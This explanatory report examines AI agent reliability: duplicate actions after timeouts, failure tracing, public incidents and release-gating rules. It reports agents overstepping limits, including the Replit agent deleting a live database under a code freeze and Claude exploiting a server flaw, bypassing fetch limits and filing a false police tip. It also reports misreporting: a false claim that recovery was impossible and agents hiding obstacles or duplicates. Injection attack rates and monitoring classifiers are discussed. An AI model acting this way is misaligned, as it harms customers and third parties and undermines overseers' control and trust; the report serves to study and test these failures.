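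In Li's main experiment, where the model decides whether to retry, Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated an action in 14% of runs with faults that a lookup could resolve, such as a lost confirmation. The tasks differ from those in *UndoBench*, but Li also tested automatic retries directly. With automatic retries, every action happened exactly once in only 50% of runs, down from 72%. The differences between the four models also nearly disappeared, with all four scoring between 48% and 51%.

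Harnesses that left the decision to the model had similar duplicate rates. The rate was 27% to 30% for three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI) and 26% for a minimal harness running the same models.

### Checking before retrying

After a timeout, an agent can check whether the charge went through before retrying. In Li's tests, the six strongest models usually did this. When only the confirmation was lost, they repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker models. This was not simply because they avoided retries, since agents completed the task 99% of the time when the original request had never taken effect.

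Every task ended with an instruction to perform each action exactly once. Without that instruction, the duplicate rate after faults that a lookup could resolve rose from 12% to 22% across six models. The weaker models accounted for most of the rise, with their rate increasing from 29% to 51%.

A lookup can mislead the agent if the first request is still on its way. In another of Li's tests, the action took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent the request. In the renewal example, the agent would get a timeout, find no charge, and send the renewal again. The first request would then arrive, and the customer would pay twice. The six strongest models caused a duplicate in 56% of these runs, with rates ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

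Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem. Suppose an agent always completes the renewal within ten minutes when the first request has been lost. It must send a second request within those ten minutes. If the first request is instead delayed and arrives after eleven minutes, every lookup before then gives the same result as if it had been lost, so the agent still sends the second request and the customer pays twice. The agent can guarantee the renewal without risking a double payment only if the delay has a known limit or the service recognises repeated requests.

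Waiting works well when the limit is short. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs exactly right. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour got only 84% right and took an average of 50 simulated minutes per task. With keys automatically attached to every request, 94% of runs were right and tasks took 1.5 minutes.

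An unreliable lookup can be worse than none. The strongest models repeated 28% to 31% of actions that they could look up but that had no key, and only 13% of actions that they could not look up. When they had no way to check, they usually asked a human operator, who always knew the truth in this simulation. Adding a safety layer had a similar side effect. When GPT-6 Sol was told that the layer would check before any retry, it asked the operator less often, and its duplicate rate for delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

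Sah and colleagues also tried checking before retrying, in an experiment added after the main study. Recovery was 100% in all eleven workflows that agents could complete. But in seven of those workflows, which account for 511 of the 798 successes, the harness could not check anything, so it did not retry. This was always correct because the change had always gone through. A fair test also needs timeouts where the change did not go through. Li's tests include both cases, with identical error messages.

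### Half-finished changes, refunds and rollback

Sah and colleagues could test all three timings in only four workflows. The table shows conditional recovery for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 combined.

| Method | Before the change | During the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Keys, where honoured | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Checking before retrying | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

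Almost every attempt to recover from a half-finished change failed. Checking helped only with the switch to a new software version, where the harness could detect that the new version was already running and only had to redirect traffic to it. Detecting a half-finished change is of little use if the agent has no permitted way to repair it. In the Git workflow, for example, the interrupted command had left a lock file that blocked further commands, and nothing removed it.

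Keys can help here if the service can resume where it stopped, as Li's simulated database could. Letting the request accept a key cut the duplicate rate from 25% to zero when a fault interrupted a batch of new records.

*Compensation* means offsetting a duplicate action with another action, such as refunding a second charge. Despite the benchmark's name, the main study in *UndoBench* tested neither compensation nor restoring an earlier state. Its agents had no prepared actions for offsetting earlier ones, and a client cannot return a remote payment service to an earlier state.

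Compensation also depends on someone noticing the duplicate. In Li's tests, agents that had repeated an action reported the task as completed 90% of the time, and in 80% of cases they also listed nothing as uncertain. A customer or an accountant would have to find the second charge. Even then, a refund does not undo all the harm, since the two payments may have overdrawn the customer's account, so Li still counts a refunded charge as a duplicate.

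*Rollback*, which returns the agent to an earlier saved state, can itself cause a duplicate. If the harness restores the agent to the moment before the renewal, the agent has no memory of the charge and may make it again. Wang and colleagues report that this can happen with payments in current agent frameworks, which often keep no record of the changes an agent has made in outside systems. To prevent a duplicate, such a record would have to survive the rollback.

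### Why the Princeton study found so little harm from faults

On GAIA, fourteen of the fifteen agents in the Princeton study kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 46.7% recovery in *UndoBench*, because the two studies tested different faults. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode for the Princeton study, an injected fault replaces the tool call. A booking change that returned an error had therefore never happened, so repeating it could not create a duplicate.

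The closest condition in *UndoBench* is a fault before the change. Across all twelve workflows, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 with naive retry recovered in 78.4% of baseline-solved trials when the fault came before the change, and in 21.5% when it came after. The models and retry policy were the same, so the timing of the fault accounts for the 57-point difference. The 78.4% rate is well below the Princeton scores, partly because every trial in *UndoBench* contains a fault that reaches the agent or its retry policy, while hidden retries in the Princeton study left a fault on only about 2% of calls.

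The scoring also differs in what counts as a success. On GAIA, an agent could repeat an action and still get full marks for the right answer, whereas *UndoBench* fails any run with a duplicate. Using Princeton's accuracy ratio would not change the main *UndoBench* result of 46.7%, because no trial went from failure to success.

Scores are also lower than Princeton's when faults return bad data instead of an error. In *OccuBench* (2026), a test of professional tasks in simulated workplaces, nine leading models completed 67.5% of tasks without faults and 53.4% when tools silently returned incomplete data. That drop would score 0.79 on the Princeton scale.

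## What failed runs and public incidents show

After an ordinary failure, someone has to work out what went wrong and when from the record of the run, whereas in a fault-injection test the evaluator already knows, because they caused the fault. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published an analysis of the records of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task and send each other messages.

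### From symptom back to origin

Wang and colleagues explain their method with a run from outside that sample. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, and the agent had not copied the repository.

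The method is to look for the *origin*, the earliest step where something went wrong that led to the failure, and trace its effects through the later steps. The end of this run, read alone, would show only an agent stuck in a loop.

| Part of the record | In this run |
|---|---|
| Origin | The agent chose to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory |
| Propagation | It wrote to the wrong person, then assumed that Alex had the question |
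| Contrary evidence | Visible in two observations, but unused |
| Detection and response | None |
| Symptom | 81 turns of waiting |
| Would restoring the agent's own state be enough? | No, because the account would keep its new name |

A rule that stopped the run after ten idle turns would have saved time, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

### What the 95 runs have in common

The median origin came 18% of the way through a run, and the median distance from origin to symptom was 67% of the run. In a 50-step run, that would put the mistake at step 9 and the visible failure more than 30 steps later. In 42% of the runs, the origin was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, for example by passing a placeholder file path to a tool that then reported success.

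In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 32 of those the evidence was already there when an agent made the mistake. In 60 of the 68 (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. Agents never mentioned it in 41 of those 60 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

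A problem was flagged in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or replanning. No response fully removed the error. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent repeated the same loop in another form.

These figures are a poor measure of how often agents ignore evidence, because both collections contain only failed runs. Suppose 1,000 runs go wrong early, and in 900 of them the agent notices the contrary evidence, corrects the mistake and succeeds. A study of the other 100 would find that almost no agent acted on the evidence, although 90% of all the agents did. This selection also explains why no run shows a complete repair, since an agent that corrects its only mistake will normally succeed. In a few of the failed runs, the agent did correct one genuine mistake but then failed because of another.

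### Would a judge or a restore have helped?

Wang and colleagues also recorded which safeguards could have detected and addressed each error. An independent judge reading the unused evidence would have done so in 74% of the failures, and a fixed statement of the task and its limits in 67%. These figures are judgements about what might have worked, since nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. Because the sample contains only failures, a judge that stopped every run would have addressed all 95, and the figures don't measure how often a judge would interrupt a run that was going well.

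Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error began would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions. In the other four, the error had already spread to shared state. Even in the 35 runs, something else would have had to detect the error, because saving a copy of the state doesn't reveal when to restore it. The study lists checkpointing as a safeguard that would have both detected and reached the error in only one run.

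### How far to trust the annotation

A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and annotated it. Wang and colleagues did not measure agreement with human annotators who followed the same instructions, but they compared the annotated origins with existing human labels for 88 runs. Those labels mark the "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. The annotated origin matched the label exactly in 40 runs and was within one step of it in 52. It was earlier than the label in 37 runs and later in 11.

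An earlier origin is consistent with the decisive step, since that step may act on a false belief that entered the plan before it. But agreement in 52 out of 88 is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of these runs are only about nine steps long, and two steps picked at random from nine will be within one step of each other about 30% of the time. The longer runs, with a median of 33 steps, are better evidence because the observed agreement was 45%, while random agreement would be about 9%.

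The model provider's content filter crashed 26 of 58 runs by Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. This count comes from a text search of the runs and does not depend on the human annotation. In 25 of the crashed runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the director in 21 of those 25. That agent may well have made a real mistake before the crash, but a benchmark that scores the printed answer is partly scoring the harness. Evaluators should report such runs separately from the agents' own failures.

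Both collections date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current systems. They also offered almost no opportunity for lasting damage, because in 92 of the 95 runs no action touched a shared or outside system.

### Replit's deleted database

Some public incidents have caused lasting damage, though outsiders rarely see the whole record. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit's coding agent to build an app. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live production database. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

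A code freeze was in force at the time. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters against making changes, and SFist (2025) quotes a further instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries returned no results.

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company* reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had made a "catastrophic error in judgment" and had panicked. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also told Lemkin that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database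 changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, and that its false claim nearly prevented the recovery.

The long history is an obvious possible cause, since the agent had worked with Lemkin for more than 100 hours, but only a rerun from the same point with a shorter history could show whether it mattered. The state of the outside system clearly mattered. The development version and the live app shared one database, so a command run while building the app could destroy customer records.

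Unlike in the pressure experiments, nobody was pressing the agent to break the rule. Lemkin's instructions all pointed towards stopping. If SaaStr's account is right, an unexpected tool result triggered the incident, which makes it more like a test with silent faults.

Detecting the deletion was easier than finding out whether it could be reversed, because Lemkin initially relied on the agent for that answer. Containment failed completely because the freeze existed only as text in the agent's context, and SaaStr says Replit gave users no way to enforce it. Repair was possible because Replit controlled the database.

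Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and production databases, with the agent restricted to the development database by default. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to its documentation, and promised a mode in which the agent would plan without changing anything. SaaStr thought the separation would have prevented the deletion, but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, both databases have a history, and the development database is restored together with the code.

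A pre-release test could have put the agent in a copy of the app, imposed a freeze, and made one query return nothing. The baseline run would be identical except that the query returned the usual rows. Afterwards, the evaluator could ask the agent whether deleted data was recoverable and compare its reply with the documentation. But if the agent ran a destructive command in one of every 1,000 such situations, there would be less than a 10% chance of it happening in 100 test runs. Checking whether the agent's account had permission to delete live data would have taken a few minutes and revealed the danger however rarely the agent used that permission.

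### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed four kinds of action that Claude took on real systems. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

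Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Its task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and the site was one of those pages. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October.

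Anthropic attributes most of the reported actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. This resembles the pressure experiments in which the permitted tool keeps failing, except that no manager was sending threats or deadlines, so an obstacle and an unfinished task were apparently enough to prompt the workaround.

The police tip fits that description less well. As Fortune describes the task, Claude met no obstacle and was instructed to act on pages that nobody had chosen carefully. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says Anthropic believes that stating the target, permitted actions and network limits more clearly might have prevented some of the failures. Users write vague requests every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and on classifiers, programs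 that flag suspicious actions.

Accumulated context is not needed to explain the tip. Its lasting effect was a record in a police system that Anthropic did not control.

### Eighty-one days to tell the police

*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip About* (Landymore, 2026) reports that police complained Anthropic did not inform them for months. The 81 days between the tip and the notice include both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to report it. Companies should record these two times separately, because better monitoring shortens only the first.

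Such actions are hard to find even for a company that keeps its records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic discovered this set in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and found in it a fourth case from January.

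Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity. It could not rule out less serious side effects, and the police tip from July became public a month later.

The police site's spam filter was the only containment that worked on the day of the tip. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later safeguard, a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This would be a good defence against a repeat of the cybersecurity cases, in which a misconfigured test gave Claude internet access. It might not have stopped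 the police tip, because visiting real web pages was part of the task.

In October, Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed its security and monitoring measures. This protects outsiders from the tests, but Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the reported actions also occurred during internal use, which the suspension does not cover.

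Anthropic responded by notifying the agencies, briefing the White House, and saying it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely. A correction 81 days later would have been little help to a detective who had already spent weeks following the tip.

A safer test would use copies of websites that log every form an agent submits. Some tasks would require a submission, some would forbid it, and some would leave the matter unclear. In others, the necessary data would be behind a barrier, and the correct response would be to report that the agent could not get it. Running each task with and without an explicit limit would show how much of the problem clearer instructions can solve. However, copied sites are less varied than the real web, and a model may recognise them as a test.

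### Why incidents do not give rates

Calculating a failure rate from the Replit deletion would require knowing how many other agents worked under a freeze with access to a live database. Anthropic has far better records, but the rate for its cybersecurity cases still varies widely with the set of transcripts used. Three cases in the first 141,000 transcripts give a rate of one in 47,000. Four in the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed give one in 2.3 million, and four in all 481 million give one in 120 million.

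All four cases came from tests built by the same partner, in which Claude was told that it had no internet access when it did. An operator needs to know the share of runs with that misconfiguration in which Claude broke into an outside system. None of the figures above measures that share, and most of the 481 million transcripts would not help estimate it.

Collections of incidents are also biased by how much each company publishes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases that a language model found in public documents and that had enough detail to use. Twenty-one came from Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking companies by number of incidents would therefore make the one that had published the most detail look worst.

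A single incident can still prove that a failure is possible, and that is reason enough to build a test around it.

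## What release decisions test today

A test can stop a release only if someone has decided in advance what counts as failure. AI developers publish *safety frameworks*, which set out their own conditions for releasing a model. Their system cards now include results on planted instructions, destructive actions and how models behave after meeting an obstacle, but the frameworks, and the laws that draw on them, mostly make release depend on other criteria.

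### Frameworks built around dangerous abilities

Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The original version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, has been in force since July. Its main chapters cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review. The old safety levels are now in an appendix.

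OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, and defines them in words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and OpenAI released it in September with stronger protections.

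Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also uses capability levels. Its third version, from September 2025, requires a review of the safety case before the company launches a model that has reached one of these levels. That version also added the risk of harmful manipulation, meaning models that manipulate people, not users who talk a model into a wrong answer.

A model crosses one of these thresholds by doing well at something dangerous, and the company must then add safeguards. Failures would trigger a reliability gate, but errors such as losing count in a long task or charging a customer twice don't bring a model closer to any of these thresholds.

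Numerical thresholds are rare even for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives one figure, stating that the company's internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. That figure left room for dispute over the next model, Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on that model's card, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for autonomy, because METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. In biology, no team working with the model had produced a plan that graders scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher score would have triggered the threshold.

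Outside testers often work within the same limits. Before the release of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. METR did not assess alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) or try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

### What the system cards report

The most precise figures concern planted instructions. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside material, up from 96.23%. The share of attacks that worked fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a roughly 18-fold drop. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker would have a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. Real failures probably cluster around particular attacks, which helps most targets but also means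 that an attacker who finds a working attack can reuse it. The 99.79% figure also doesn't measure how often the agent finished the user's task, which differed widely between the defences tested on AgentLure.

OpenAI and Anthropic both test long conversations, mainly to see whether a persistent user can get harmful help. OpenAI uses attackers that adapt to the model's replies over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, the same rule as pass^k. In Anthropic's multi-turn conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Neither company's tests measure whether a model can still work out Josh's profit when the facts arrive in five messages, or whether it notices a wrong total it wrote earlier.

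For destructive actions, the companies mostly report how a new model compares with older ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed its limits. OpenAI reports fewer unauthorised transactions, data losses and similar actions from GPT-6 Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. That is real progress, but an operator deciding whether to give an agent access to a live database needs to know how often the agent takes destructive actions on tasks like the operator's own.

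The release tests closest to fault injection examine how a model behaves after it meets an obstacle. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test with a broken search tool, in a group of tests on deceiving users. It is therefore more relevant to whether the model admits the problem than to whether it finds another route. OpenAI's newer *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". For Opus 5.5, Anthropic extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

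Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that the two new GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported their work. An airline's AI booking agent, for example, could resend a payment after a timeout and never mention the timeout.

Sycophancy is less prominent. No heading in the GPT-6 Astra card's chapters on safety, robustness and alignment names it, although OpenAI had to roll back a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the updated model flattered users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. It promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even where it could not measure them exactly, but it set no numerical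 threshold for doing so.

Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. One reason is that models can recognise tests. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

### Results that changed a release

When a system card includes a poor result, the company has usually released the model anyway. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal workings indicated it was aware of transgressing. The UK's AI Security Institute later tested Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge with live internet access and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports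 that the model took unsanctioned actions, some of which affected real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs.

In July, Anthropic used a comparison with an earlier model to reach a decision. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 noted that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying alignment properties. This is a reasonable way to save effort if the earlier assessment was right, but such assessments can change within weeks. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The release went ahead despite the higher rating.

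A developer can also release the same model with different access rules. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

Two bad test results did lead to changes in GPT-6.2. OpenAI found that the new models had become easier to jailbreak (to talk into giving forbidden help) and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. The second result came from an outside tester. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant, with its separate biological classifiers turned off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, including one that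 refused every such request. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the change fixed a second layer of protection.

The clearest behavioural gate applies before public release. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that can block internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment before its staff could use the model widely as a coding agent. It also paused work that did not comply with the new safeguards. The card describes this gate without giving a passing score. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise places alignment testing at internal deployment, after sandboxed research and before public release.

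Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task. Under the code, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). In the PropensityBench scenarios, where the permitted tool never works, an agent following this code would stop and accept failure. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans a revision to guide development from 2027. The rule does not yet have a test or a pass mark, so it describes the conduct Microsoft wants without showing that a model has learned it.

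### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to the subject. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, especially those that arise from contact with people or other systems. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require every high-risk system to have a fail-safe plan.

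The cybersecurity part covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to change what a system does by exploiting its weaknesses, and it explicitly includes inputs designed to cause mistakes. A planted instruction fits that description well, but a customer who keeps insisting on a wrong answer fits it less well because the customer is authorised to use the system. The general duty of robustness would have to cover that case.

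Article 15 contains no scores, but Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before it goes on the market, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance and suited to its purpose. The provider chooses both the metrics and the thresholds. A company selling an agent that screens job applicants could choose pass^5 and a limit on duplicate rejections, or it could choose accuracy on fresh applications. It would have to justify the second choice against Article 15, but the text does not explicitly require testing with a long history, a wrong stored note or a lost confirmation. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider also assesses for itself whether the system complies.

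The duty falls mainly on providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or market it under their own name. Listed uses include recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, and a separate category covers AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. Ordinary customer service is not on the list, so an airline's booking agent would normally fall outside Article 15. So would a general-purpose model by itself. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but for systemic risks rather than everyday faults.

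Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### State laws in the United States

The American state laws apply to the developers of the largest models and leave the testing to them. GovAI notes that company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as well as for the EU's rules. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and to describe their risk assessments when they release a new model. Catastrophic risk covers events such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage,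 so an agent that charges a few thousand customers twice would fall far below the threshold.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protects whistleblowers, and lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. Releasing a model after a poor test result could therefore be unlawful in California if the developer had promised in its framework not to do so, though the law does not require developers to make that promise.

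New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes similar duties to publish a framework, a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in a state law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits can expose a company that skips the tests it promised to run, but they do not add a recovery test to a framework that lacks one.

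| Document | Main requirement | Long context, misleading framing or recovery | Numerical threshold | Can a poor result stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Risk reports, external review | Results in system cards, not set as conditions | Rare | Company's judgement |
| OpenAI's framework and internal gate | Safeguards for dangerous abilities; alignment tests | Some alignment tests overlap | Levels defined in words | Yes, including internal use |
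| Google DeepMind's framework | Safety case at set capability levels | Not set as conditions | Levels defined in words | Company's review |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Testing and robustness of high-risk systems | Faults and attacks, but no named test | Provider chooses | Yes, from December 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Framework, release report, incident reports | None named | None | If the developer's framework says so |
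| New York RAISE Act | Framework, incident reports | None named | None | No pass mark in the law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework, annual audit from 2028 | None named | None | No pass mark in the law |

### Government tests of agents

Government institutes have tested agents more extensively than legislation requires. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its staff used planted instructions to attack an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the strongest attack they developed for this model worked 81% of the time. Repeating attacks 25 times raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model is old, but both results are reasons to ask how hard the attackers tried before trusting a figure like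 99.79%.

The institutes of Singapore and South Korea studied leaks that happen without an attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports tests of three agents on 12 routine tasks, such as handling refunds, booking flights and preparing files for new employees. The environments contained irrelevant and sensitive material alongside what the agent needed, and a second language model played the user. None of the agents was both fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios. Agents often finished a task but also opened records they didn't need or sent information to the wrong person.

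Each task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, each testing either correctness or safety. A language model judged the agent's actions as well as its final reply. For example, it checked whether an email contained a password by reading what the agent had passed to the email tool. This catches a leak that the agent leaves out of its final reply, and Baek and colleagues found agents whose claims did not match their actions.

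The scoring also addresses a problem that PropensityBench leaves open: an agent that gives up can look perfectly safe. If an agent never sends the email, the judge marks the criterion about passwords in the email as not applicable, and the safety score excludes that criterion. An agent that meets the first two of a task's ten safety criteria and then breaks down therefore gets a safety score of 100%, based on only those two. Baek and colleagues also track how often criteria did not apply, which shows whether an agent handled the risk or never reached it.

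The two institutes shared the scenarios but built their tools and harnesses separately, to find out whether the implementation affected the results. If a failure appears in both versions, it is less likely to be caused by a quirk of one harness. Differences between the versions are harder to explain, because the tools, the simulated user and how the agent contacted that user could all have contributed. The simulated user also sometimes swapped roles with the agent, and some agents behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation.

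The study set no pass mark and was partly meant to develop methods that other testers could use. Most of its services were local copies without internet access, so that a mistake could not do lasting harm outside the test. The exception was Slack, which the testers could not easily reproduce, so the agents posted to a real workspace.

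## Should release depend on these tests?

Several researchers who built these tests want releases to depend on them. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the minimum scores they suggest for moving an agent out of a pilot should rise with the agent's autonomy. A programmer who reads everything a coding assistant writes can throw away the bad suggestions, so an assistant that is right 90% of the time is still useful. If a refund agent fails unpredictably 10% of the time, nobody catches its mistakes before they reach the customer. The study's online summary, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, goes further and recommends that organisations require reliability certification before deployment.

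In March 2026, five Princeton researchers responded to the US government's request for comments on the security of AI agents. Their *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) treats unreliability as a security problem even when nobody is attacking. If an airline's agent approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two, the airline is not really enforcing its policy. It may also be liable, since a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible in 2024 for what its chatbot had told a customer. The submission recommends stricter thresholds for a chatbot that handles money than for an internal research assistant. For unsupervised work in critical infrastructure, it repeats the threshold of 99.9% to 99.999% from the researchers' earlier post, but it gives no figure for customer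 service.

Sehwag and colleagues want tests of conduct before deployment for a different reason. A capability test shows what a model can do today, but the model may be hiding an ability or may gain one later, so PropensityBench tests what a model does when given simulated tools. The same reasoning applies to an agent that only answers questions this month and gets access to the payment system next month. Sehwag and colleagues don't propose a pass mark either.

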